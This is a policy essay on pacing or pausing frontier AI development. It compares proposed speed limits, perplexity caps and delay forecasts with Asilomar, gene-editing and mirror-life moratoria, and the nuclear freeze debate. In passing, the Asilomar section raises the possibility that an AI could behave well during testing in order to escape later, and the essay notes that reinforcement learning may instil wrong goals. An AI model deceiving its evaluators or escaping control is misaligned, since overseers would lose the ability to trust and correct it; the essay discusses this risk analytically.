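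They fear that even a perfectly aligned system might be beyond our control if it were vastly beyond our understanding. They say they would rather never build superintelligence than give up humanity's control over its future, and they call this "a commitment every frontier lab should be willing to make" (quoted in Faisal, 2026, *OpenAI Calls for Shared Limits on Superintelligence to Keep Humans in Control*). Taken literally, this commitment goes further than Amodei's promise, because a company that didn't know whether it could keep control would have to hold back.

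A limit has to be set on something measurable, and a week earlier Pachocki had suggested perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. In the first stage of training, called pretraining, a language model learns by predicting the next word, or part of a word, in a huge amount of writing. To calculate perplexity, researchers take text the model hasn't seen and record the probability it gave to each word that actually came next. Suppose these probabilities were 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and 1/4 for four words. Their product is 1/256, and the fourth root of that is 1/4. The perplexity is 1 divided by this, or 4, so the model was as uncertain as if it had been choosing among four equally likely words. Researchers often use the natural logarithm of perplexity instead (here about 1.39) and call it the loss.

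Better models have lower perplexity, so companies would agree not to go below a set figure until people could understand and monitor AI behaviour well enough. Unlike the limit on training operations in MIRI's draft treaty, this limit would not weaken as training methods improve, because perplexity measures how well a model predicts, however it was trained.

However, perplexity does not measure what a model learns after pretraining, when companies use reinforcement learning to teach it to write code, solve scientific problems and act as an assistant. Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, points out that two OpenAI models, GPT-4o and o3, had roughly the same pretraining loss but scored 127 and 149 on a measure of capability. Much of the difference came from reinforcement learning.

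In his reply of 4 December, *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Anthropic's chief science officer published the company's own loss figures and offered to collaborate (Kaplan 2026). But he argued that a limit on loss would miss much of what makes models capable, would be easy to game, and would push companies towards more reinforcement learning. The last objection is the most serious, because Christiano fears that reinforcement learning will give models the wrong goals. A limit on pretraining could therefore make the riskier part of training a larger share of the whole.

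*Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal* (Larsen, Lifland and Westover, 2026) gives a simple example of gaming. A company could train a very capable model never to use the letter Z. The model would then give zero probability to every word containing a Z, and a single zero makes the product of the word probabilities zero and the perplexity infinite, which is the worst possible score. Auditors would notice that trick at once, but subtler tricks might get past them, and Pachocki didn't say who the auditors would be.

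If nobody cheated, a limit might make a year's progress take nearly two years, judging by Ivanov's *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve*. Among models that anyone can download, capabilities at a fixed perplexity improved about 52% as fast as those of the best such models overall, with a likely range of 35% to 75%. Ivanov isn't sure the result applies to the leading companies, which might make faster progress in the later stages of training if they could improve only those stages.

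Larsen and colleagues still support the limit, because companies could amend a flawed standard once they had one and a partial slowdown is better than none. They worry most about overhang, because researchers would keep finding better pretraining methods that nobody was allowed to use. Someone could steal those methods, or a company could use them all at once when the limit loosened. Larsen and colleagues would therefore restrict research on pretraining methods too, much as the draft treaty restricts AI research.

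### How much time pacing would buy

The measures Amodei has proposed might buy much less than the extra year or two that he thinks would make such a difference.

In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier*, Häggström (2026) assumes that six more generations of Claude would take us to the point of no return. If Anthropic made no progress during each 14-day wait, the total delay would be 84 days. On the same assumptions, the 60-to-90-day wait that Amodei wants in law would add 12 to 18 months, which is about what he hopes for.

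But while they waited, researchers would keep using the previous model to help improve the next one. Lifland reports forecasts from the AI Futures Project that account for this. The figures are medians with wide uncertainty, and they rest on the generous assumption that the longer wait starts in January 2027 and covers every small improvement.

| Measure | Delay to full automation of AI research | Delay to automation of nearly all white-collar work |
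|---|---|---|
| 60-to-90-day legal wait | About 2 months | 3.5 to 5 months |
| 14-day wait, kept up throughout | About 2 weeks | About 4 weeks |

In the same model, Anthropic's six-week postponement of its training run delays dangerous capabilities by only two or three days, because the company's other research continues. Lifland thinks this figure is slightly too low. An agency could lengthen the waiting period, and the capability thresholds could add delay, but the speed limit as first proposed would delay dangerous capabilities by much less than a year.

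Lifland's larger disagreement is about how much time we need. Amodei writes that with the right choices we can make the risks "very small", and he seems to think a slowdown in the United States might be enough. The AI Futures Project thinks making the risks that small would take many years, far longer than the American lead over China. The next table shows why the speed of safety research matters so much. It assumes that superintelligence would carry a 20% risk of extinction if nobody slowed down, and that research during the delay removes a constant share of the remaining risk each year.

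| Share of remaining risk removed each year | Risk after a 5-month delay | Risk after a 2-year delay | Delay needed to reach 1% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 19.1% | 16.2% | 28 years |
| 50% | 15.0% | 5.0% | 4.3 years |
| 90% | 7.7% | 0.2% | 1.3 years |

To bring the risk down to 1% in two years, research would have to remove 78% of the remaining risk each year. Amodei may believe this is possible, because he thinks current models are very informative, and AI systems might do much of the safety work themselves. The AI Futures Project accounts for that possibility but still doubts that we are a year or two from knowing, with high confidence, how to align superintelligence. If it is right, only an international agreement could provide enough time, which is why it wants the United States to pause first and then negotiate.

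It still supports much of Amodei's law, including risk assessments, outside testing and embedded evaluators. But it would rather limit the computing power that companies may use for AI research than let them pass a capability threshold by arguing that their safety has improved. Computing power is easier to measure, and nobody yet knows how to judge such arguments well.

Mowshowitz's criticism is more basic. He says Amodei mostly asserts, rather than argues, that careful work and moderate caution can reduce the risk to an acceptable level. Mowshowitz accepts that safeguards deal with most of the problems of today's systems, but he thinks even the best practices Anthropic could spread by example would be "woefully inadequate" for superintelligence. His criticism of the essay seems right. Amodei explains why developers' choices affect the risk, but that doesn't show that any available choice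 would make it small.

### Objections to slowing down at all

Some opponents of a moratorium also oppose pacing. Trump and Huang both rejected the September proposal. Trump's reason was that people were warning of things that would not happen, which is equally an argument against any sacrifice to prevent them.

Barnett's argument about lives lost to delay applies to pacing too. About 26 million people die in five months. Even if faster AI progress could have saved all of them, their deaths would only be as bad as adding about a third of a percentage point to the risk of extinction. A five-month delay would therefore be worthwhile if it cut the risk from 20% to 19%, but not if it cut the risk only to 19.9%. Supporters of pacing, like supporters of a moratorium, have to claim that the extra months would do some good.

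Others accept the need for restraint but don't want the companies in charge of it. Karpf (2026), in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?*, agrees with Amodei that commercial incentives can make the dangers worse, and asks whether the industry should be allowed to police itself. The November outline partly addresses his concern, because an agency would set the waiting period and the government could block training, but until Congress passes something like it, Anthropic decides for itself how long to wait.

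### Is pacing just a smaller moratorium?

A moratorium need not halt all of AI. Amodei insists that pacing "does not mean halting model training or technical progress", but his speed limit would be a short moratorium on one activity, using a new frontier model to improve its successors. OpenAI's limits would also be a moratorium if a law enforced them, since companies would have to stop at each limit until their safeguards were good enough. These limits resemble the 2025 call to prohibit superintelligence until people could build it safely, which Altman did not sign.

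Amodei's waiting period differs in kind from a conditional ban because it ends on schedule whether or not anyone has learned how to make the model safe, while a conditional ban continues until someone has. His capability thresholds are closer to a conditional ban. If safety research stalled and the regulator applied the thresholds strictly, no company could legally train the next model. Someone who supports the thresholds has accepted that a halt could be right in some circumstances, and disagrees with supporters of a moratorium about whether those circumstances already exist.

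The race argument also applies to pacing. Amodei estimates that the American lead over China is rarely more than six to twelve months. If China kept going, a five-month delay would use up between two fifths and five sixths of that lead, whether American companies stopped for five months or worked more slowly for longer. The year or two of delay he hopes for could use up all of it.

Enforcement and overhang also remain problems. Inspectors would have to watch what researchers did with each new model, and the company would have a more capable system ready to use when the wait ended.

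Pacing addresses the fear of a permanent halt better than a moratorium does. Companies could still sell new products, so investors would have less reason to leave, and safety researchers would keep getting stronger models to study. Pacing is also easier to pass, since more Americans choose slowing down than stopping when a poll offers both. These are good reasons to prefer pacing if a few months are enough to reduce the risk. But if that takes ten years, the agency would have to keep lengthening the wait, and companies, investors and China would eventually respond much as they would to a moratorium.

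## Why did biologists who called for a halt fight the laws that followed?

Amodei would accept new laws on AI but not a halt. In the 1970s, some of America's leading biologists took nearly the opposite position. They asked scientists everywhere to stop certain experiments, but three years later many of them fought bills to regulate the same research. They had warned of epidemics and cancer, not extinction, but their letters show in unusual detail how people can warn of a danger and then reject the demands that follow.

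The experiments used recombinant DNA, which is made by joining DNA from different sources. In 1971, Paul Berg, a biochemist at Stanford, was planning to put DNA from SV40, a monkey virus that causes tumours in hamsters, into *E. coli*, a bacterium that lives in the human gut. Robert Pollack, a microbiologist who had heard about the plan from Berg's student, telephoned to object. Berg postponed the experiment, although there was already some reassuring evidence: several million people had received polio vaccine contaminated with SV40, and nobody had found a change in their cancer rates. Fredrickson (1991) tells the story from the records in *Asilomar and Recombinant DNA*. He ran the National Institutes of Health (NIH), the main American funder of medical research, during the dispute.

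Two years later, Stanley Cohen and Herbert Boyer found a much simpler way to join DNA, and other scientists began asking Berg for materials. According to Distillations' *An Absolute Good?* (2025), a history of the episode, callers would describe "some kind of horror experiment", and Berg would find they had not thought about the dangers at all.

### What the 1974 letter asked

In July 1974, Berg, Baltimore, Boyer and eight colleagues published a letter in *Science*, *Potential Biohazards of Recombinant DNA Molecules*, asking scientists throughout the world to put off two types of experiment. The first gave bacteria a new resistance to antibiotics or a new ability to make toxins. The second linked DNA from animal viruses, including those that cause cancer, to DNA that can copy itself inside a cell. The letter asked scientists only to think carefully before joining other animal DNA to bacterial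 DNA, and it did not ask for limits on other research in the field.

The signers wrote that their concern rested on "potential rather than demonstrated risk". They reasoned that *E. coli* lives in people's intestines and swaps genes with other bacteria, some of which cause disease, so new DNA might spread widely with unpredictable effects. They also asked NIH to set up a committee to study the hazards and write guidelines, and called for an international meeting early the next year.

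This pause, usually called a moratorium, was voluntary, and no government enforced it. The National Library of Medicine's *Recombinant DNA Technologies and Researchers' Responsibilities, 1973-1980* still describes it as universally observed. It helped that the letter named a few experiments and that scientists could expect a decision within months.

### Asilomar and the federal guidelines

About 150 scientists attended the meeting, held in February 1975 at Asilomar, a conference centre on the Californian coast. James Watson, who shared a Nobel Prize for discovering the structure of DNA, had signed the letter but now wanted to end the pause without the strict categories of rules that one working group had proposed. Maxine Singer, one of the organisers, asked him what had changed in six months. There was still very little evidence about the hazards. Joshua Lederberg, another Nobel laureate,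 feared that the group's recommendations would end up "crystallizing into legislation".

On the third evening, lawyers explained that scientists could be personally liable for an accident, which seems to have focused the scientists' attention. The next morning, they agreed to end the pause and proceed with safeguards. Only four or five people voted against the final statement, including Watson, Lederberg and Cohen. Cohen protested that he could not support a text he had not seen.

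The safeguards required more secure laboratories for experiments that seemed more dangerous. The biologist Sydney Brenner also argued for using bacteria too weak to survive if they escaped. NIH adopted the statement as interim rules the following day and issued full guidelines on 23 June 1976, which set four laboratory levels, P1 to P4. The guidelines were compulsory only for federally funded research, so private companies could ignore them.

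### From laboratory safety to wider demands

On the day NIH issued the guidelines, a public dispute over the research began in Cambridge, Massachusetts. Harvard wanted to build a P3 laboratory there, and the mayor, Alfred Vellucci, suggested that its scientists might create an incurable disease or a monster. After packed hearings, the city council voted for a three-month halt. The halt covered whole categories of laboratory, so it also stopped some work with animal DNA that Berg's letter had only asked scientists to consider carefully.

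The city appointed a review board of residents with no stake in the research, including a nurse, an engineer and a social worker. The board heard at least 75 hours of evidence. In February 1977 the council let the work resume under rules that Time's *DOOMSDAY* describes as only slightly stricter than the federal ones. The board took the biologists' safety question seriously and reached an answer quite close to theirs, but it insisted that such decisions not be left to the "inner circles of the scientific establishment".

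Other critics wanted much more than safe laboratories. Park and Thacher wrote *Dealing With Experts* (1977) for Science for the People, a left-wing group that included molecular biologists. They thought the technology's eventual uses were probably a greater threat than an accident. They feared, for example, that employers would screen workers for genetic weaknesses instead of making workplaces safe, and they wanted the public to control science policy. Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, told television viewers that the issue was "whether we should do this stuff in the first place". At a National Academy of Sciences forum in March 1977, protesters led by the activist Jeremy Rifkin chanted "We shall not be cloned", according to *The Scientists' Faustian Bargain*, an article in Reason magazine that was hostile to regulation.

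Better containment could not satisfy people who objected to genetic engineering itself. Berg's letter had drawn their attention to the research, but they would still object if he revised his estimate of the risk.

By 1978, members of Congress had introduced 16 bills. Senator Edward Kennedy's alarmed biologists most. It would have set up an 11-member commission to license laboratories and send inspectors, and six members would have had to be people who had never worked in biological research. Fines could have reached $10,000 a day. A milder House bill left regulation to the health secretary. Neither bill would have stopped the research. Their inspections and official approval made them closer to the law Amodei wants for AI than to a moratorium.

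### The campaign against the bills

In the summer of 1977, biologists protested against the proposed laws at the Gordon Conferences, the annual series of research meetings where biologists had first voted to raise the alarm in 1973. Sullivan reports in *Legislating the Laboratories*, a New York Times article, that 137 specialists at one conference signed a protest, and 140 of the 164 biologists at a second conference signed another. The 140 declared that no one had found any sign of actual danger, and that the rules could deprive society of advances in medicine and farming.

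Some biologists who had called for the pause were among the most active opponents of the laws. At the meeting in April 1974 that led to the letter, Norton Zinder had said that if the group "had any guts at all" it would tell people not to do these experiments. Three years later, he lobbied furiously against a restrictive bill that the New York legislature had passed, and the governor vetoed it as a threat to academic freedom, according to Xconomy's *Amid Gene Editing Worry, A Return To Biotech’s 1st “Asilomar Moment”* (2015).

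A letter from Berg (1977) to Daniel Nathans, another signer, shows how carefully they planned. Berg enclosed four drafts of a joint statement against legislation. Zinder wanted to wait for things to settle before publishing anything. Berg was inclined to disagree, but he had just heard that Kennedy was withdrawing his bill. He thought that if they could get a National Academy committee to oppose legislation, "the matter might die" without a public statement.

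The legislation failed, though not only because of the lobbying. Xconomy attributes the failure partly to animosity between two House committee chairmen. The Harvard Crimson reported in June 1978 that influential senators disagreed with Kennedy over whether federal rules should override local ones.

Watson went furthest in rejecting the original call. He described the pause as "a silly emotional response" that should make scientists ashamed, and thought himself a "jackass" for signing the letter. Berg did not go that far. When an interviewer asked him in March 1977 whether he regretted the call, he said it had been right at the time and that he didn't know what he would do if he had to do it again.

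### Why they opposed the laws

One reason was new evidence. Roy Curtiss, a microbiologist at the University of Alabama, is the clearest example of someone it persuaded. In 1974 he stopped experiments he was already doing and sent the signers a 16-page memorandum that argued for tighter restrictions. By 1977 he had altered K-12, the laboratory strain of *E. coli*, so that it could multiply only under special conditions. According to a summary of a letter from Curtiss (1977), he had come to see work with K-12 as harmless and wanted NIH to relax its rules.

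Other specialists agreed. At a 1977 workshop in Falmouth, Massachusetts, about 50 participants concluded unanimously that inserting DNA could not make K-12 cause an epidemic. Tests on volunteers also suggested that the bacteria could not establish themselves outside the laboratory.

These findings were more informative than the lack of accidents. In an unpublished statement drafted in February 1978, Berg noted that scientists had carried out more than 250 studies without any sign of harm. But if every study had carried a 1% chance of causing visible harm, there would still have been an 8% chance of seeing none in 250. Nobody would have accepted a 1% risk per study, so biologists also needed to know why K-12 was unlikely to cause disease.

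Anyone convinced by this evidence could coherently stop calling for restraint, because p had fallen almost to zero and there was very little left for a law to prevent. Most of the AI developers who oppose a moratorium can't give this reason, because they still think the danger is large. Christiano's estimate of it rose during 2026.

But evidence does not explain why Watson changed his mind, since he had already done so by February 1975. He and others also disliked outside control. Several opponents of the bills compared them to Lysenkoism, the Soviet government's suppression of genetics under Stalin. Sullivan answered that the purpose of the American bills was "not to decree what is true but what is safe". His distinction is right, though a safety rule can also prevent discoveries. Lederberg (1977) warned senators that regulation would endanger scientific freedom.

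In a letter to Senator Harrison Schmitt, Berg (1979) declared himself "unalterably and unequivocally opposed" to any law regulating recombinant DNA research. He now thought society had more to fear from government intrusion than from the research itself. Because he was comparing two dangers, he might have reached a different conclusion if the research had turned out to be riskier. His view was less absolute than a pure defense of scientific freedom, which would have required opposing the bills even if K-12 had been dangerous.

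Biologists also feared that a law would be rigid. Berg complained that researchers already waited months for approval under the guidelines and needed further reviews if they altered an experiment. Some were moving to foreign laboratories. A law might be harder to relax than guidelines, and cities and states could add their own rules. Singer (1977) warned that local regulation would cause confusion, but she wanted the NIH guidelines to apply to private industry as well, so she evidently did not object to outside control in principle. Sullivan thought many researchers, fearing ill-informed local rules, had decided that the House bill was the best they could hope for.

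The biologists' fear of rigid law looks fairly reasonable in hindsight. NIH loosened its guidelines at the end of 1978, moved nearly all experiments to the lowest level of concern in January 1980, and stopped making the guidelines mandatory the year after. Kennedy's commission could have relaxed its rules too, but probably more slowly, since most of its members would have had no experience with the research. Amodei similarly worried about writing strict AI laws too early.

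### How the risk turned out

Fifteen years after Asilomar, Fredrickson noted that none of the hazards the scientists debated there had appeared. At first, most researchers used weakened bacteria and secure laboratories, so the early record could not show that these precautions were unnecessary. The record since 1980 is much better evidence, because far more people did the experiments under far looser rules.

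Fredrickson also argues that nobody should judge Asilomar by what people learned afterwards, since checking for a danger is not foolish just because the danger turns out to be small. The pause delayed a few kinds of experiment by about seven months. David Baltimore, who set aside some of his own polio work, still thought decades later that things would have been a lot worse without the pause.

The biologists' experience gives only limited reassurance about AI, because they could test K-12 directly, and a bacterium could not behave well during a test in order to escape later, as an AI might. AI researchers do share one of their difficulties. As Fredrickson points out, the experiments the biologists had put off were the ones most likely to show whether the danger was real. The biologists solved this by resuming work with weaker organisms and better containment, which is roughly what people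 who favour pacing want for AI.

### Heritable genome editing

The argument over a moratorium returned with CRISPR, a method of editing DNA that Jennifer Doudna and Emmanuelle Charpentier developed in 2012. A child who grows from an edited embryo can pass the changes on to later generations. In March 2015, Doudna, Berg, Baltimore and 15 others wrote in *Science* that scientists should strongly discourage any attempt to create such a child while people discussed the safety and ethics. They did not object to laboratory research.

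In November 2018, the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twin girls whose embryos he had edited. The following March, the geneticist Eric Lander, Charpentier, Berg and 15 others called in *Nature* for a global moratorium on heritable editing. Countries would agree voluntarily not to allow it for a fixed period, perhaps five years. After that, a country could approve a particular use if it gave public notice, assessed the case openly and had broad agreement among its own people.

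Doudna did not join them. She thought the proposal largely repeated what scientists had been discussing for years. She objected that a moratorium had no definite end and offered no path to responsible use. She preferred strict regulation that would rule out clinical use until the scientific and ethical questions were resolved. Later that year she wrote in *Science* that moratoriums were no longer strong enough.

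The disagreement was partly about the word "moratorium". Lander's moratorium had a fixed first period and a path to later approval, and both proposals would have stopped anyone from making another edited baby for the time being. But He Jiankui had gone ahead despite the 2015 appeal, so Doudna had good reason to want rules with legal force. A person who rejects a moratorium may therefore want something at least as strict. This is true of Amodei only if his capability thresholds would actually stop companies with inadequate safeguards.

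Berg's signature is more surprising, given what he had told Senator Schmitt 40 years earlier. But the laws he fought in the 1970s would have regulated laboratory experiments, while the 2019 proposal covered only the creation of gene-edited children. He could consistently want governments to restrict that and leave laboratory experiments alone. Support for a moratorium has also grown since. In May 2025, three leading organisations in cell and gene therapy called for a ten-year international moratorium.

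### Mirror bacteria

In December 2024, 38 scientists called for a halt to work towards creating mirror bacteria. Many of life's molecules have a handedness, like gloves. DNA is right-handed, and cells build proteins from left-handed amino acids. In a mirror bacterium, all of these molecules would have the opposite handedness. Axios' *Scientists call for halt on creation of "mirror life"* (2024) reported that the ability to make one was at least a decade away.

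Immune systems detect bacteria largely by the shapes of their molecules, so many immune defences might fail against bacteria whose molecules have reversed shapes. These bacteria could then multiply unchecked in people, animals and plants. Scientific American's *Deadly ‘reverse’ cells can destroy us unless scientists stop them* describes an imaginary outbreak in which a pet carries the bacteria into a garden, they grow in the soil, and their spread becomes irreversible. This is much closer to an extinction-level risk than anything in Berg's letter.

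Some of those who gave the warning had spent years working towards the technology, as two of them explain in Think Global Health. Kate Adamala, a synthetic biologist, had herself tried to create mirror cells, according to Scientific American's *Creating ‘Mirror Life’ Could Be Disastrous, Scientists Warn*. Dr Perrin, a critic quoted by the American Association of Immunologists (AAI, 2025), thought the scientists had paid too little attention to how the immune system might respond and to the drugs doctors could use.

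The call has since gained support. In February 2025, participants at a conference for Asilomar's 50th anniversary signed a statement that nobody should create mirror life unless research convincingly showed it would not pose severe risks. The Biologist's *Danger in the mirror* reports that UNESCO's bioethics committee went further and recommended a precautionary global moratorium. Nearly a hundred scientists, ethicists and policymakers met in Paris in June 2025, and The Debrief describes a consensus that self-regulation would not be enough.

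Governments have done less. Britain's main research funder only added mirror biology to its guidance on research that people might misuse, and the biosecurity expert Paul-Enguerrand Fady told The Biologist he was disappointed that no immediate moratorium had followed. Meanwhile, the United Nations' scientific advisory board concluded in March 2026 that the ability to develop mirror life was growing, according to BBC Science Focus. Researchers have already made enzymes that copy mirrored genetic material.

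These scientists probably want a halt partly because it would take away so little (in the terms used earlier, c is close to zero). Mirror molecules may be useful as drugs, but chemists can make them without building a living mirror cell. No company sells mirror bacteria, and no government seems to think it must have them before its rivals. The size of the danger cannot be the whole reason, because Hubinger and Amodei also warn of a catastrophe without calling for a halt.

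The excuse that someone else would do the work anyway is also weaker here. If Adamala's laboratory stops, no competitor is a few months behind and ready to finish the work. That could change as the methods become cheaper, which is a good reason to agree on a halt early. AI companies already earn a great deal from systems that may lead to superintelligence, and each can point to several others that would continue if it stopped.

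Scientists who agree that nobody should build a mirror cell now disagree about which earlier steps to stop. A ban on the finished cell would restrict very little research, but a ban on its components could interfere with useful work, and any law would need inspectors and penalties. The biologists of the 1970s had also agreed on a narrow voluntary halt, then clashed with politicians over bills to license whole laboratories. The scientists who warn about mirror bacteria have yet to face a bill like Kennedy's. Berg would not accept one by 1979, but the view in Paris that self-regulation is not enough suggests that many of these scientists would.

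## Why did some scientists who feared nuclear war reject a freeze?

By the time Berg and his colleagues fought laws to regulate their research, most of them had come to think the research was safe. Andrei Sakharov, by contrast, believed that a nuclear war might kill everyone. Yet he had doubts about a freeze, the most popular plan for stopping the arms race, and was willing to see the United States build new missiles.

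Sakharov helped design the Soviet hydrogen bomb and later became the country's best-known dissident. By 1983 the government had exiled him to the closed city of Gorky. Sidney Drell, a Stanford physicist who advised the American government on arms control, sent him two speeches about nuclear war, and Sakharov answered in an open letter, *The Danger of Thermonuclear War* (1983). He cited an estimate that an attack on the main cities of the Northern Hemisphere would kill 750 million people by blast alone. Fire, fallout, hunger and epidemics could kill many more. He called all-out nuclear war "collective suicide" and thought that, "with a certain degree of probability", it would destroy humanity as a species.

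### What the freeze campaign asked for

In 1979 several American peace groups wanted the United States to stop making nuclear weapons even if the Soviet Union did not. Wittner recounts in *The Nuclear Freeze and Its Impact* that Randall Forsberg, an arms control researcher, told them most Americans would agree with them if they asked both superpowers to stop. Her 1980 proposal called for a mutual freeze on testing, producing and deploying nuclear weapons and the missiles and new aircraft meant to carry them. Each side could maintain the weapons it already had until the two negotiated reductions.

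The idea of a freeze spread quickly. According to the National Academies' *The Nuclear Freeze*, 74% of Americans in an April 1982 poll supported a freeze that both sides could verify. That November, voters approved a version of it on 25 of 28 state and local ballots. The House of Representatives rejected a freeze resolution by two votes in 1982 and passed a heavily amended one in 1983, but the Senate blocked it.

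President Reagan objected that the Soviet Union was ahead and that a freeze would keep it there. The Soviet Union had given much the same reason in 1964 for rejecting an American proposal to freeze some weapons. But by 1982, Soviet leaders were calling for a freeze. A halt that preserves each country's position appeals more to a country that thinks it is level or ahead. China might therefore object to a halt that preserved the American lead in AI, even if it feared superintelligence. It would have less reason to object to a single limit for all countries, because it could catch up to that limit.

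### Sakharov's objections

Drell thought the United States needed only a reliable deterrent, meaning enough weapons to devastate the Soviet Union after any attack. It already had them. He therefore opposed the MX, a planned American missile with ten warheads, and thought, with some reservations, that both countries could freeze their arsenals at their current numbers.

Sakharov found this argument "very strong and convincing" but incomplete. If retaliation means suicide, an aggressor might bet that the victim would rather surrender. If Soviet troops were winning a conventional war in Europe, or the Soviet Union had used a few nuclear weapons there, an American president could destroy the Soviet Union only by starting a war that might kill everyone. Sakharov concluded that the West needed to match Soviet strength in conventional forces and in any limited nuclear war the Soviet Union could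 force on it.

He also thought the West needed "something that it can give up" in negotiations. The Soviet Union had a large lead in powerful silo-based missiles and was unlikely to surrender it for nothing. Offering to give up the MX might make a deal easier, preferably before the missile was built. If the West had to spend a few billion dollars building it first, perhaps it should. But if the Soviet Union verifiably destroyed its own missiles, he wanted the West to scrap the MX and make other large cuts.

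His third reason was Soviet behavior. He described relentless Soviet expansion since 1945 and said that Soviet citizens did not know who had decided to invade Afghanistan. He complained that Western campaigners against American missiles in Europe made no demands on Moscow. This complaint was not a fair objection to the freeze, because the freeze would have bound both sides.

Sakharov accepted that his approach might mean another ten or fifteen years of the arms race, but thought this was worth it if it made all-out war less likely. In an invented example, the chance of nuclear war is 1% a year under a freeze, 2% during a race, and 0.2% after deep cuts. If ten years of racing led to deep cuts, the chance of war over 50 years would be about 25%, compared with 39% under a freeze that never led to cuts. If the race continued for all 50 years without cuts, the chance would be 64%. Racing would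 therefore be safer only if it had at least a 62% chance of producing the cuts. If a freeze also had a 30% chance of leading to them after ten years, racing would need a 79% chance to be safer.

Sakharov knew that the MX could also make war more likely in the meantime. He calculated that 100 of these missiles would carry 1,000 warheads, each with a 60% chance of destroying a silo. If the United States aimed two at each of 500 Soviet silos, only 80 would survive. One missile could therefore destroy about four on the other side, which gives both countries a reason to fire first in a crisis.

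Even so, Sakharov did not reject a freeze outright. The Christian Science Monitor reported that he thought it unrealistic, but he doesn't call it that in his letter. He was discussing Drell's version, which limited the number of weapons and allowed newer types to replace older ones. The campaign's version would have banned the MX, so his argument about bargaining counts more strongly against that version. Drell also saw flaws in the campaign's version, but he said he would vote for it because it gave politicians a mandate for arms control.

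### How supporters replied

Many physicists supported the freeze, including Feiveson and von Hippel at Princeton. In *The freeze and the counterforce race*, published in January 1983, they worried mainly about weapons accurate enough to destroy the other side's missiles in their silos. The United States planned to add more than 10,000 such warheads. About two thirds of Soviet strategic warheads were in silos, compared with a quarter of American ones, so the Soviet Union might respond by preparing to launch its missiles as soon as it detected an attack. Its leaders could then have less than ten minutes to decide whether a warning was real.

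Sakharov agreed that missiles in silos were especially dangerous. He hoped the MX would persuade the Soviet Union to trade its own away, while Feiveson and von Hippel feared it would make Soviet leaders quicker to use them.

Feiveson and von Hippel also denied that the United States was dangerously behind. They calculated that if the Soviet Union struck first during a crisis, the United States would still have about ten times the explosive power needed to destroy 72% of Soviet industry. This is a good reply to Reagan but not to Sakharov, who accepted that the United States could destroy the Soviet Union and doubted only that a president would choose to do so.

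Their better reply to Sakharov was that nobody could rely on keeping a nuclear war limited. The American government estimated that a Soviet attack on American nuclear bases alone could kill between 24 and 45 million people. A Soviet leader who expected the United States to surrender after that would be taking an enormous gamble. This reply did not address Sakharov's worry about conventional war, but both he and Drell wanted the West to strengthen its armies, and a nuclear freeze would not have prevented that.

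The planned silo-destroying weapons could help in bargaining only if the United States was willing to give them up, and Reagan's negotiators had not offered to give up any of them. The Federation of American Scientists (1983) added that the United States had pioneered missiles with multiple warheads, and that its own missiles had then become vulnerable to the Soviet version.

Another objection was that the Soviet Union could cheat. Feiveson and von Hippel answered that negotiators had already worked out how to check the most important parts of a freeze, including missile flight tests. Small cruise missiles would be harder to monitor, but the Soviet Union could hardly hide enough of them to create a threat as serious as the arms race.

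### Who was right?

In October 1986, Reagan and the Soviet leader Mikhail Gorbachev agreed at Reykjavik on the goal of nuclear disarmament. They failed to agree on the first cuts, because Gorbachev insisted on limits to the Strategic Defense Initiative (SDI), Reagan's plan to shoot down missiles from space.

Gorbachev released Sakharov from exile two months later. In speeches published as *Of Arms and Reforms*, Sakharov told a forum in Moscow in February 1987 that the Soviet Union should stop making cuts conditional on a deal over SDI. He called SDI a "Maginot line in space", expensive and easy to defeat with decoys, extra warheads and attacks on its satellites. If the United States deployed it anyway, he said, the Soviet Union could halt its cuts and build countermeasures.

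Two weeks later, the Soviet leadership agreed to negotiate separately on medium-range missiles (von Hippel, 2017, *Sakharov, Gorbachev, and nuclear reductions*). The treaty that Reagan and Gorbachev signed that year eliminated about 2,700 missiles. Another treaty, in force from 1994, greatly reduced long-range weapons. By 2017 each side had about a fifth as many warheads on its long-range missiles as in 1987.

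These treaties give some support to Sakharov's view of bargaining. Warrior Maven's *China's Nuclear Weapons Explosion* argues that a freeze would have left the Soviet SS-20 missiles in place and prevented the American deployment made in response, so there would have been no deal to remove the SS-20s. But this assumes that a freeze would not have led to reductions, which were the campaign's next step.

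Some evidence also supports the campaigners. Sojourners, a Christian magazine, credits the disarmament movements of the 1980s with starting the process that led to the cuts. That probably gives the movements too much credit, but von Hippel reports that one of Gorbachev's close advisers urged him to separate the missile talks from SDI mainly because of public opinion in Europe and the United States. Soviet scientists had also convinced Gorbachev that he could counter SDI for a tenth of its cost to the Americans.

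The 1987 treaty did not cover the MX, so we can't conclude from any of this whether the United States needed the missile. We also can't know how a freeze would have turned out, because nobody tried one. The Soviet government that signed the treaty had a new leader, who was releasing political prisoners and allowing more open debate, so Sakharov's description of Soviet conduct in 1983 no longer fully applied.

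Sakharov denied that SDI had pushed the Soviet Union into negotiating and said it was getting in the way. This is consistent with what he wrote about the MX, which he wanted the United States to trade, whereas Reagan wouldn't trade SDI. But Sakharov was badly wrong to say there was no chance that the Soviet Union would collapse, which it did within five years.

Gorbachev had also tried a unilateral pause, suspending Soviet nuclear tests in August 1985. The Reagan administration dismissed the gesture and continued its own tests, but von Hippel writes that the pause impressed Democrats in Congress, who forced an end to American testing in 1992. Only North Korea has tested since 1998. A unilateral pause that seemed to fail may therefore have contributed to a much wider halt. It helped that Gorbachev could resume testing without having lost much, which might not be true of an AI company that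 stopped training for two years.

### Bethe and the hydrogen bomb

Sakharov and the freeze campaign were arguing about weapons that both countries already had, but Hans Bethe had to decide whether to help create a new one. He had led the theoretical physicists at Los Alamos, the laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs. In October 1949, Edward Teller asked him to work on the hydrogen bomb. In the National Museum of Nuclear Science & History's *Hans Bethe's Interview (1982)*, Bethe recalled that he decided not to and told the government's scientific advisers that the country should not build the bomb.

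President Truman ordered the development of the hydrogen bomb in January 1950. That April, Bethe (1950) argued in the *Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists* that a war fought with hydrogen bombs would destroy the liberties it was meant to defend. He also thought the bomb would make the United States less safe, because the country had more large cities than the Soviet Union and many were near the sea. The American decision, he thought, might well have caused the Soviet Union to make the same one. He believed the only valid reason to build the bomb was to deter others from using it, and he wanted the United States to promise never to use it first.

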